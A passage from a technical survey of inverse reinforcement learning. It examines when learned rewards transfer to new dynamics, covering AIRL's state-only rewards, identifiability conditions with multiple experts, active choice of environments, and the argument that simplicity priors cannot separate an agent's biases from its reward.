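| A, right | C | −0.154 | C |
| B, forward | G | 0 | stays at B |
| B, back | A | −0.171 | A |
| C, forward | stays at C | −0.073 | G |
| C, back | A | 0 | A |

An agent that replans with the advantage table can go left and push the wall at B forever, which earns a total of 0. The open route through C earns −0.154 + 0.9 × (−0.073) = −0.22, so the agent pushes the wall. Under the state-only reward, the open route is worth 0.81 and pushing the wall is worth 0, so the agent reaches the goal.

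This failure is general because no entry in an advantage table is positive and every demonstrated action earns 0. The demonstrator's old policy therefore stays optimal for this reward under any dynamics.

### What an unrestricted adversarial learner recovers

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, trains a policy π together with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator. In its basic form, the discriminator is

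D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where f is a learned function and π(a | s) is the learner's own probability of taking the action, which the algorithm already knows.

Including π in the formula makes it possible to extract a reward. In ordinary adversarial imitation, the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere once the policy matches the demonstrator, so it contains no information about the reward. AIRL's discriminator also ends at 1/2, but this requires exp f = π, so at the optimum f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with noise level λ = 1, this equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the soft advantage.

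Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, points out that this is not new information. Economists who study sequences of choices have long computed the same differences in value directly from how often people choose each option. An unrestricted AIRL learner trains in the environment, but the reward it learns is still log π, which transfers no better than a copied policy, as in Shehab and colleagues' grids.

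### Splitting the reward from the value

To separate the goal from the dynamics, Fu and colleagues restrict f to the form

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Here g is the reward to keep and h is a shaping term. With deterministic dynamics and a true reward r that depends only on the state, the advantage has exactly this form:

A*(s, a) = r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s).

The discriminator can therefore reach its optimum with g = r and h = V*. In the moved-wall example, setting g to 1 at G and 0 elsewhere, and h to the four values, reproduces every number in the advantage column. The wall then affects only h, which gives C a low value, so the agent can plan with g alone when the wall moves.

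After initializing the policy and the discriminator, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust g and h by logistic regression, so that the discriminator better separates the demonstrator's steps from the policy's.
3. Set the policy's reward to log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a, s') − log π(a | s).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method.

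The −log π term is the bonus for randomizing, so the policy moves towards the soft-optimal one for f. Late in training, the policy no longer makes its early mistakes, and the discriminator can stop penalizing them. Fu and colleagues warn that this makes the final reward hard to optimize from scratch, as reward transfer requires. They reduce the problem by including the policy's samples from the previous 20 rounds when training the discriminator. In their simulated robot tasks, they also made g a linear function and h a neural network, so those rewards were simple in form as well as in their inputs.

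The split has little effect unless g does not depend on the action. If g can depend on the action, Kang shows that any h fits, because g can be a shaped version of the advantage that offsets h. For example, when h = 0, g is the advantage itself.

Discarding h matters less, at least in theory. Since f takes the next state as input, it is an ordinary shaped version of g and has the same optimal policy under any dynamics. With the wall at B, f gives −0.09 for each push. Its total is 0 for the open route and −0.81 for going left and pushing forever. A practical reason to drop h is that it may be badly wrong in states that were rare in training.

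### When the recovered reward is unique

A reward is disentangled when its optimal policy matches that of the true reward under every dynamics in a stated set. Fu and colleagues prove that an inferred state-only reward is disentangled for all dynamics if the true reward is also state-only, both rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy in training, and the training dynamics are decomposable. They also show that AIRL recovers such a reward in deterministic environments. Kang's version of the result includes the constants, with g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c and h(s) = V*(s) + c for some number c.

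Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. In the moved-wall example, A leads to B and C, B leads to G and A, and C leads to itself and A, so all four states are linked.

The proof compares two state-only rewards, r and r', that give the same soft-optimal policy. Their advantages are equal, so if Δ(s) is the difference between their values, V'(s) − V(s), then

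γΔ(s') = Δ(s) − (r'(s) − r(s))

for every possible transition. The right-hand side does not depend on the action, so every state that the agent can reach in one step from s has the same Δ. Links spread this equality to all the states. With Δ equal to a constant c, the two rewards differ only by (1 − γ)c.

Gleave and Toyer give a simple case where the condition fails. On a grid coloured like a checkerboard, every move takes the agent to an adjacent cell of the other colour, so no white cell is linked to a black one. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every white cell and subtracting 1 from that of every black cell does not change the best behaviour in training, because the changes along any path cancel in pairs (0.9 − 0.9 × 1). Suppose the true reward is 1 per step on a single black cell. The true and altered rewards are both state-only and both fit the demonstrations perfectly, but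 they lead to different behaviour in a new environment where the agent can stand still. Under the true reward, the agent stays on that black cell. The altered reward is 0 there and 0.9 on every white cell, so the agent stays on a white cell instead.

Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard robot simulations or Atari games satisfy it.

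The leftover constant can also change which behavior is best. It is harmless if the task never ends or if the agent keeps receiving it after the end, but many implementations give zero reward after an episode ends. In the moved-wall example, adding 0.2 to all four states would then make staying at B forever worth 2, compared with 1.35 for taking the open route to the goal. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing methods in environments with a fixed length, where the agent cannot change the total by ending the episode early.

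Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. This is correct for rewards over state–action pairs. If all the actions in a state have the same effect, a state-only true reward makes them equally good, while a reward that differs between them creates a preference. But the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and it is too strong for those. Potential shaping, for example, usually makes a reward depend on the next state but leaves the policy unchanged.

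### Random effects of actions

AIRL's form, f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), may not fit environments where actions have random effects. Two actions taken in s might both sometimes lead to s', although one is better on average. Their advantages differ, but f is the same for both whenever they lead to s'. Fu and colleagues treat f in such environments as a one-sample estimate of the advantage. Kang describes a variant that replaces h(s') with its average under a model of the dynamics, and notes that this fixes the mismatch but doesn't make the reward unique.

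The proof also fails when the dynamics are random. Equal policies then require only that every action in a state leads to the same average Δ, and a Δ that varies between states can satisfy this. Fu and colleagues do not restrict their disentanglement theorem to deterministic dynamics, but their argument holds only under that restriction, which Gleave and Toyer state explicitly.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three states. The agent never leaves either end state, and from the middle state it moves to each of the three with probability 1/3. All the states are linked, but if every action has these same probabilities, the demonstrator has no reason to prefer any action, so nothing about the reward can be inferred from its behaviour.

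Zhang and colleagues propose replacing decomposability with a condition on the matrix P of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy: the rank of P − I should be one less than the number of states. This can't be sufficient, because P averages over actions. If every action has the same effect, P can satisfy the rank condition even though the demonstrations reveal nothing about the reward. Identifiability depends on how the effects of the actions differ, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) state a necessary and sufficient condition in those terms in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that an equivalent condition applies to action-dependent rewards when the learner observes experts in two environments.

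### Demonstrators who never make mistakes

The uniqueness results also assume a soft-optimal demonstrator. In the moved-wall example, the log-odds of going left rather than right at A are γ(V(B) − V(C))/λ, so how often the demonstrator turns the wrong way measures the difference in value between B and C. A strictly optimal demonstrator always goes left, which shows only that the difference is not negative.

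Several state-only rewards then fit equally well. Each reward in the table below makes the demonstrator's action the best in every state during training.

| Reward at (A, B, C, G) | Behaviour when the wall moves to B |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | takes the open route through C |
| (0, 0.1, 0, 1) | goes to B and stays there |
| (0, 0, −1, 1) | never enters C |

With a reward of 0.1 at B, staying there forever is worth 1. From A, going to B is worth 0.9, while the open route is worth 0.81. In training the agent could not stay at B, so the extra reward had no visible effect. The −1 at C had no effect either, because the demonstrator already avoided C. A state-only reward can therefore still depend on incidental features of the training dynamics. The guarantee relies on the information in the demonstrator's mistakes, and a learner needs many demonstrations to measure how often rare mistakes occur.

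It also relies on modelling those mistakes correctly. If only the noise level λ is wrong, the learner recovers the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, which doesn't affect strictly optimal planning. Assuming the wrong type of noise is worse. Zhang and colleagues show that if the demonstrator is optimal in the ordinary sense but the learner's policy optimizer includes a bonus for randomizing, the recovered reward contains an extra term that depends on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the training dynamics.

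They conclude that AIRL should train its policy with an optimizer that has no such bonus. But the extra term comes from a mismatch between the demonstrator and the optimizer, and it disappears when the demonstrator is soft-optimal with the same noise level. Their result is therefore not a reason to avoid the bonus in general. Even when the demonstrator is strictly optimal, removing the bonus does not make the reward unique, as the moved-wall rewards show.

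### Preferences that depend on actions

A state-only reward cannot represent a penalty for acting, such as one for effort, fuel or wear on a joint. Suppose the agent at B can walk or run to G, and running reduces its reward by 0.2. Both actions lead to the same place, so under a state-only reward they are equally good, and a soft-optimal agent would run half the time. If the demonstrator nearly always walks, no state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for when some state-only reward fits an observed policy, so a researcher with good enough data could test the state-only assumption.

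One remedy is to include more information in the state. If the state includes the battery's charge, a penalty for energy use can be written as a state-only reward. A reward equal to the change in charge at each step ranks all policies the same way as a reward equal to (1 − γ)/γ times the current charge, because the two differ only by shaping. With γ = 0.9, the second reward is about 0.11 per unit of charge. The planner then needs a model of how each action drains the battery in the new environment.

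*Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021) adapts AIRL to clinical decisions by making the reward depend on the next state, to match clinicians' reasoning more closely. This change is small, because a reward of r(s') for the next state ranks policies the same way as a reward of r(s)/γ for the current state. The reward still scores only outcomes, with no penalty for the treatment itself.

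Economists usually keep actions in the reward and assume they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and its cost is an input to the model. Kang prefers this approach because it identifies rewards that depend on actions without requiring deterministic or decomposable dynamics, and calls the anchor a normalization that does not restrict the agent's preferences. This is true for behaviour in the training environment, but transfer requires the correct anchor value, because a wrong one selects a differently shaped reward over state–action pairs that can fail when the dynamics change.

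The loss from ignoring actions can be small. The standard rewards for simulated running robots include a small penalty for effort, yet Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, found that state-only rewards scored within 10% of state–action rewards on all five such tasks without transfer, and higher on two. With AIRL, the state-only version scored less than half as much as the unrestricted one on the Half-Cheetah running task, although the gaps on the other three tasks were much smaller. Since the state-only reward of Zeng and colleagues did well on Half-Cheetah, AIRL's training procedure probably caused much of that shortfall.

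### Maximum-likelihood IRL with a state-only reward

Zeng and colleagues use no discriminator. They choose the reward parameters θ that make the demonstrator's actions most probable:

maximize E_demonstrator[Σ γᵗ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)], where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for the reward r_θ.

With a state-only reward, the gradient is

E_demonstrator[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(s_t)] − E_π_θ[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(s_t)].

A gradient step raises the reward of states that the demonstrator visits more than the learner and lowers the reward of states that the learner visits more. The formula for the gradient does not include the demonstrator's actions, so the method can learn from recordings of states alone, such as a car's positions without the driver's pedal inputs.

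The likelihood also has a simple interpretation. Each log π_θ is a reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one, so the values cancel along a trajectory. Maximizing the likelihood then amounts to minimizing

E[V(s₀) under π_θ] − E[V(s₀) under the demonstrator's policy],

with both soft values calculated from r_θ. The method looks for a reward under which the demonstrator falls as little short of optimal as possible. It needs no separate shaping term like AIRL's h, because the learner computes the values from the reward when it improves its policy.

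Finding π_θ exactly for every θ would be slow, so the algorithm alternates one policy improvement with one gradient step, estimating the gradient from one demonstrated trajectory and one from the current policy. Over K rounds, with a step size proportional to 1/√K, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. If the reward is linear in known features, the likelihood is concave and the algorithm approaches the best possible fit. If the reward is a neural network, the algorithm is guaranteed only to converge to a point where the gradient is zero. In neither case is it guaranteed to recover the true reward. On the checkerboard, the true and altered rewards have the same likelihood, so the result could depend on where the algorithm started.

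Zeng and colleagues favor state-only rewards. They argue that a lower-dimensional description of preferences is more likely to support predictions under new dynamics or in new tasks, because the estimated reward is less sensitive to the dynamics of the demonstration environment. They add that plain imitation can perform poorly in healthcare and driving, where the learner and the expert may face different dynamics.

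Lower dimension is the weaker part of this argument, because a state-only neural network can have millions of weights and still exclude rewards for actions, such as the shaped one at the junction. Zeng and colleagues also call state-only rewards "insensitive" to changes in the dynamics. "Less sensitive" is more accurate, since the rewards of 0.1 at B and −1 at C are both state-only and both fail when the wall moves.

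## What the theorems say about transfer

Fu and colleagues proved that a learner can infer a state-only reward in one suitable environment and use it under any other dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2023) conclude in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the standard models of behaviour allow no such guarantee. Both results can hold because they concern different sets of rewards.

### Why one environment is not enough

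Skalse and Abate let the reward R(s, a, s') depend in any way on the state, the action and the next state. They also assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact policy in every state, which is more than real demonstrations could provide. Even so, two rewards that produce this policy need not share their optimal policies once the dynamics or the discount factor changes. This result holds for demonstrators who are strictly optimal, soft-optimal, or follow the exponential rule with ordinary optimal values.

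Two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can have different best choices once the dynamics change. Suppose one button leads to a red or a blue room with equal probability, another button earns 0.4, and the episode then ends. One reward function gives 1 for the red room and 0 for the blue, and a second reverses these values. The first button earns 0.5 on average under both functions, so the demonstrator behaves the same way. If that button later always leads to the blue room, it earns 0 under the first function and 1 under the second, so it remains the best choice only under the second.

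A reward shaped using one discount factor can lead to the wrong policy under another. Suppose an agent in room L can stay there for zero reward or move permanently to room M, where the true reward is 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, moving is worth 9. Shaping with a potential Φ of 100 in M and 0 in L gives a reward of 90 for moving and −9 for each step in M, so moving is still worth 90 − 81 = 9. If γ rises to 0.91 and the shaped reward stays fixed, moving is worth 10.1 under the true reward but 90 − 91 = −1 under the shaped one, so an agent optimizing the shaped reward stays in L.

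Skalse and Abate write that the optimal policies for a learned reward will "presumably" be similar to those for the true reward when the change is small. The example shows that this also requires a limit on the size of the rewards, since a large enough Φ can reverse the choice after any increase in γ, however small.

The framework assumes that the learner has the demonstrator's policy for every state, so transfer to new start states requires no further information. Under that assumption, a copied policy transfers just as well as a learned reward.

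The same lemmas apply to a learner that assumes the wrong dynamics or discount factor when it infers the reward. It can end up with the wrong optimal policy even if it never leaves the training environment. Skalse and Abate find this surprising for the discount factor, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily.

### Which restriction restores the guarantee

If the reward depends only on the state and the action, it cannot treat the red and blue rooms differently after the same button. Shaping survives in an averaged form:

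R'(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s') | s, a] − Φ(s).

The shaped reward at the junction failed when the doors changed because the average uses the training dynamics. With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward has 100 entries, and demonstrations in one environment leave 20 degrees of freedom undetermined, one for each state's value of Φ. In a task that never ends, only one of these, adding the same constant to every entry, leaves optimal behavior unchanged under all dynamics.

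Restricting the reward to depend only on the state removes the other 19 if the training dynamics are deterministic and decomposable, which is how AIRL gets its guarantee. The restriction also lets the reward transfer to a different discount factor, because the learner recovers the reward up to a constant.

Skalse and Abate write that restricting the rewards leaves their results "largely unaffected", but they add that the negative results might not hold. Their example is rewards that are non-zero on a single transition, where they say the discount factor no longer affects the optimal policy. That is true if the dynamics are deterministic, but it can fail if they are stochastic. For example, an agent might have a short route that reaches the rewarded transition in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never reaches it, and a long route that always reaches it in three steps. The agent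 should take the short route when γ = 0.5 and the long one when γ = 0.9.

Another result concerns sparse rewards. If the true reward is probably sparse, a learner that returns a sparse reward whenever one fits will probably succeed, provided that all the sparse rewards that fit are equivalent. This condition fails at the junction, where the true reward and the shaped one are equally sparse but not equivalent.

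### Watching experts in two environments

A learner can instead leave the reward unrestricted and observe experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics. A change to the reward then goes undetected only if it is a shaping in all of those environments.

An agent is in one of two rooms, X and Y, each with two buttons. In the first environment, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 takes it to the other room. In the second environment, the buttons swap functions. The table shows what shaping with Φ = 1 in X and 0 in Y adds to the reward in the first environment, with γ = 0.9.

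| Room and button | First environment | Added reward | Second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, button 1 | stays in X | −0.1 | moves to Y |
| X, button 2 | moves to Y | −1 | stays in X |
| Y, button 1 | stays in Y | 0 | moves to X |
| Y, button 2 | moves to X | 0.9 | stays in Y |

The addition has no effect on behaviour in the first environment. In the second, it would give an agent an extra 0.9 reward per step for staying in Y, so an expert there would behave differently, and the learner can rule the addition out.

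Paul Rolland and colleagues turned this idea into a test in their 2022 paper on learning from multiple experts. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, gives the condition as

rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

Each block has a row for every state–action pair and a column for every state. E marks the current state, P⁰ and P¹ hold the next-state probabilities in the two environments, and |S| is the number of states. The columns of each block span the reward changes that leave the expert's policy in that environment the same. The rank is one less than the number of columns when constant shifts of the reward are the only changes in both spans. In the two rooms, the four columns have rank 3, so two soft-optimal experts determine the reward up to a constant.

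The expert doesn't need to have anything useful to do in the second environment. If both buttons moved the agent at random with the same probabilities, any preference between them would have to come from the reward for pressing them. Such an environment, combined with the first, would also satisfy the rank condition.

### How different the environments must be

The rank condition is all-or-nothing, and it assumes exact knowledge of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate the problem using an example with two states, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. In one environment, the agent goes to the bad state with probability 0.75 whichever action it takes. In the other, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero.

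With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, a soft-optimal expert chooses that action about 49.8% of the time, while an expert with the opposite reward chooses it about 50.2% of the time. A learner needs about 50,000 visits to the bad state before this gap is twice the standard error. With fewer visits, it can easily infer the reward with the wrong sign. Both rewards depend only on the state, so restricting the learner to state-only rewards does not rule out the wrong one.

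Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that the opposite reward causes a loss of 4.81 in a new environment. That figure is correct if one action in the bad state keeps the agent there and otherwise the agent moves permanently to the good state. The printed formula names the wrong state, and the loss under that formula would be only about 1.1.

They replace the yes-or-no test with angles between the two sets of invisible changes. The first angle is always zero, because both sets contain the constants. The second, θ₂, measures how close the sets come to sharing anything else. If each expert falls at most ε short of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in any new dynamics is at most

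ε / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ depend on the size of the problem, the rewards and the noise in the experts' choices. In the two rooms with swapped buttons, θ₂ is about 84 degrees. If the second environment instead matched the first except that each button did the other's job 1% of the time, θ₂ would be about 0.6 degrees. The rank condition would still hold, but with the same constants the bound would be about 18,000 times larger.

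Even with well-chosen environments, the bound is too loose for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. For ordinary soft-optimal experts, it contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward and τ the noise level. With γ = 0.9 and R = τ = 1, this factor alone is about 485 million. A different model of randomness, based on Tsallis entropy, avoids the exponential. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their conditions as sufficient for the worst case and leave open how much the constants can be improved.

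With only one expert, their guarantee covers nearby dynamics. The loss is at most

(2/η) · max{2ε/σ, D² sin²θ_max},

where θ_max is the largest angle between the old and new dynamics, and D is the largest distance between any two rewards the learner allows. D supplies the limit on reward size that was missing in the example with rooms L and M. This theorem does not favour rewards over copied policies, because a good policy also loses little when the dynamics change only slightly.

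A grid experiment with wind tested the two-expert result. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the learner received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. The inferred reward was then tested in a south wind, and in still air with the actions relabelled. It transferred better when the wind was stronger, and stronger wind also increased θ₂. Besides learning from varied data, the algorithm used an L1 constraint that kept the sum of the absolute rewards at or below 1. The tests varied the wind and the amount of data but not that constraint.

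### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, while changing the friction in a simulator or the walls of a maze is easy. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the dynamics for the next demonstration from a fixed list.

The method measures how strongly the expert's policy would respond to a small change in each part of the reward. A few demonstrations can determine a part that produces a strong response, but no amount of data can determine a part that produces none. The learner adds up this information over all the demonstrations so far and picks the dynamics that would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still least certain. These calculations need a rough estimate of the reward, so the learner first cycles through all the available dynamics.

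The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the expert's noise level. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the worst loss over the list shrinks roughly in proportion to

d*·d/(nm),

where d is the number of independent reward directions that the listed dynamics can reveal, and d* is a related measure that also reflects noise in the data. The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the first phase. For a learner that keeps cycling through the list, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of d, so active choice helps most when the list is long and repetitive.

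A short list of correct features also lowers the number of demonstrations needed, because d* is at least proportional to d and the bound therefore grows with at least the square of d.

For dynamics outside the list, the bound gains a second term that more demonstrations do not reduce. It comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but cannot be learned from any listed one. Only a better list of environments or an assumption about the reward can shrink this term.

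In the experiments with ten small random environments, inferring a reward from all ten in turn only tied with cloning when their diversity was uneven. IRL did better when the learner chose which environments to learn from. The worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics fell from 0.20 to 0.14 when the learner started choosing after a first phase, and to 0.13 when it chose from the start. An earlier method, which looks for environments where the current reward is likely to fail, reached 0.17. When diversity was uniform, choosing made almost no difference (0.029 compared with 0.032). The reward was unrestricted throughout, so the gains came from the choice of data.

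Villin and colleagues also used sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of unknown value. A learner that actively chose mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what one that cycled through the mazes achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In such a maze, if it is open, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than another. The first phase, which the proof requires, slowed learning in both experiments.

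### Averaging over the rewards that fit

Sometimes a learner has demonstrations from one environment and no grounds for restricting the reward. It must then choose a policy even though the rewards compatible with the demonstrations lead to different policies. Lazzati and Metelli compare three ways to choose. Planning with an arbitrary compatible reward works if that reward is the true one. Minimizing the worst loss over all compatible rewards is cautious but hard to compute. They prefer to minimize the average loss, which requires a weight for each reward.

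The usual weighting treats all rewards with entries between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose an agent in room X can stay or move permanently to room Y, where it has two buttons with separate rewards. Y is worth more on average because the agent can always press the better button. With γ = 0.9, staying in X is optimal for only 35% of the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli call such a weighting biased and replace it with one that makes every deterministic policy equally likely in the training environment.

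Calling this "biased" is debatable, because equal uncertainty about every reward does imply that a room with more options is more likely to contain something good. A learner cannot be neutral about both rewards and policies. The replacement also depends on the training environment, although the demonstrator's goals presumably do not. Lazzati and Metelli note that it may not be neutral in other environments.

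Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, the policy that maximizes the average reward also has the smallest average loss. Under this weighting, the average reward has a simple formula. For a strictly optimal demonstrator, it is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, it is log π(a | s) after rescaling.

Both formulas reward repeating the demonstrator's actions, so in the moved-wall example the agent would still push the wall at B forever. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues found log π could fail as a reward in new environments, but they defend it as the best choice on average when nothing else is known.

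Their simulations use a 10 by 10 grid in which the arrow actions later move the agent in the opposite direction. The averaged reward leads the agent to seek out visited cells where it can repeat the demonstrated actions. A cloned policy acts at random in unvisited cells, and they call its behaviour "quite meaningless". It also cannot respect new constraints such as forbidden cells. They present these comparisons as pictures, without scores under a true reward, so the comparisons do not measure success.

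The arbitrary reward in the comparison also produced behaviour unrelated to the demonstrator's, but the test is flawed as printed, because that reward was almost certainly incompatible with the demonstrations to begin with. The recipe gives each undemonstrated action a random bonus or penalty, whereas a compatible reward can only penalize those actions. With four such actions per state, all four are penalized in only about one state in 16.

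An unbiased prior and a simplicity prior are competing ways to settle what the demonstrations leave open, and they make different predictions. The unbiased prior, which weights all policies equally, leads the agent to repeat old actions, while a simplicity prior that favors rewards on states can lead it to try new ones, such as taking the open route through C. The choice between the priors depends on what real demonstrators want, and a prior's neutrality is not evidence that it matches this.

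A learner can also do both, first restricting the reward and then averaging, as with the average over state-only rewards on the three-state chain.

### Carrying estimation error into a new environment

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) resolve the ambiguity as economists do, by fixing an anchor (such as the reward for giving no treatment) that singles out one reward. They then study how errors in estimating that reward affect planning in a target environment where the learner has recorded transitions but no expert.

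The sequential method infers the reward from the source environment and then plans with it in the target. Errors can come from misestimating the source dynamics, misestimating the target dynamics, or solving the source equations imperfectly. An imperfect solution leaves a residual that becomes part of the inferred reward, so the planner also optimizes for it in the target.

The joint method solves the source and target equations together, which is equivalent to adding a correction to the target equation. If the source solution leaves a small residual, the target equation shifts, and the correction shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction. This cancels the residual's direct effect, but errors in the estimated dynamics remain.

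Hao and colleagues tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. The target environment differed from the source in its dynamics, discount factor and noise level. The learner had 2,500 episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target. In the table, regret is the shortfall in value under the true reward, and value error is the mean squared error in the estimated values of the target states.

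| Target noise level | Regret, sequential | Regret, joint | Value error, sequential | Value error, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 72.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 22.6 | 2.9 |

The joint method cut the value error by 87% to 92% but the regret by only 1% to 4%. A policy depends on how the values of the actions in a state compare, so an error that raises or lowers them all by the same amount doesn't change the policy. Better value estimates would still help someone predict how well a treatment policy will do before using it.

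Distance from the true reward is also a poor guide to how well a reward transfers. At the lowest noise level, a variant of the joint method had a reward error of 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the sequential method and 4.8 for the full joint method, but its regret was 0.168, the same as the full joint method's.

The joint method loses some of the portability that motivates IRL, because the learner has to solve the source problem again for each new target. The experiment included neither a copied policy nor a reward with a simplicity constraint. It is evidence about how to use an inferred reward, given the right anchor, but not about whether a simple reward transfers better than a complicated one.

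### Guarantees from simplicity and from varied data

| Guarantee | Assumption about the reward | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| any dynamics (Fu and colleagues) | depends on the state alone | one soft-optimal expert in a deterministic, decomposable environment |
| any dynamics (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | bounded size | two soft-optimal experts under sufficiently different dynamics |
| nearby dynamics (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | bounded size | one soft-optimal expert |
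| the listed dynamics (Villin and colleagues) | weighted sum of known features | demonstrations under dynamics chosen from the list |
| a given target (Hao and colleagues) | known anchor | one soft-optimal expert, plus transitions from the target |

Of the five guarantees, only that of Fu and colleagues uses simplicity, in the form of a limit on the reward's inputs, to resolve the ambiguity left by a single environment. The two-expert guarantee and that of Villin and colleagues resolve it with varied dynamics, although Villin and colleagues' guarantee requires fewer demonstrations when the feature list is short. None of the five relies on the reward being sparse or having a short description. All of them assume that the learner correctly models how the demonstrator chooses actions.

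## Simplicity priors when the demonstrator makes mistakes

All the guarantees in the previous section assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. But people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner that has to infer both the mistakes and the reward, and argue that a preference for short descriptions is not enough to do this.

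### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner p as a function that takes a reward R and returns a policy. The planner therefore includes all of the demonstrator's biases and miscalculations. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The learner knows π and the environment exactly, so it can learn nothing more from observation.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think, based on the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

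Some compatible pairs are available for any policy π.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for the others |
| anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for the others |

Negating both the planner and the reward gives another pair that produces the same policy. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Someone who wants R and pursues it competently therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants −R but systematically acts against it.

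### No free lunch

The indifferent planner returns the policy π for every reward, so every reward belongs to some compatible planner-reward pair. Behaviour alone therefore does not constrain the reward.

Hedging does not solve this problem either. Whatever policy the learner follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward. This largest loss, M = V_best − V_bad, occurs under some reward R, where V_best is the value of the best policy and V_bad is the value of some bad policy. If the learner's policy is worth V under R, its loss under R is V_best − V. Its loss under −R is at least V − V_bad, because the learner's policy is then worth −V and the bad policy is worth −V_bad. These two losses add up to at least M, so one of them must be at least M/2.

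Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which published the paper, saw little novelty in the bound and considered the result about simplicity the main contribution.

### Short descriptions do not select the true pair

The usual escape from a no-free-lunch result is a prior that favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Their proof has three steps:

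1. A short program can turn any compatible pair into the policy, by applying the planner to the reward.
2. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the pairs in the table.
3. Each of those pairs is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair, where c covers the extra instructions.

Negating the planner and the reward also changes the length by at most c bits.

The proof is valid, but the strength of its conclusion depends on the size of c. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability. If c is 10 bits and the true pair is the simplest, it could be up to 1,024 times as probable as a degenerate one. The NIPS reviewer of an earlier draft asked for an upper bound on the constant. The published version gives no number and instead calls a programming language reasonable if c seems intuitively low enough.

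Simplifying only the reward makes the problem worse. If the planner is unconstrained, an L1 penalty on the reward selects the zero reward paired with the indifferent planner. Penalizing only the planner allows the greedy pair. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state excludes the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, whose rewards depend on the action, but not the zero reward or the negation of a state-only reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting running time toward complexity, but this does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself.

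### Whether the true pair is more complicated

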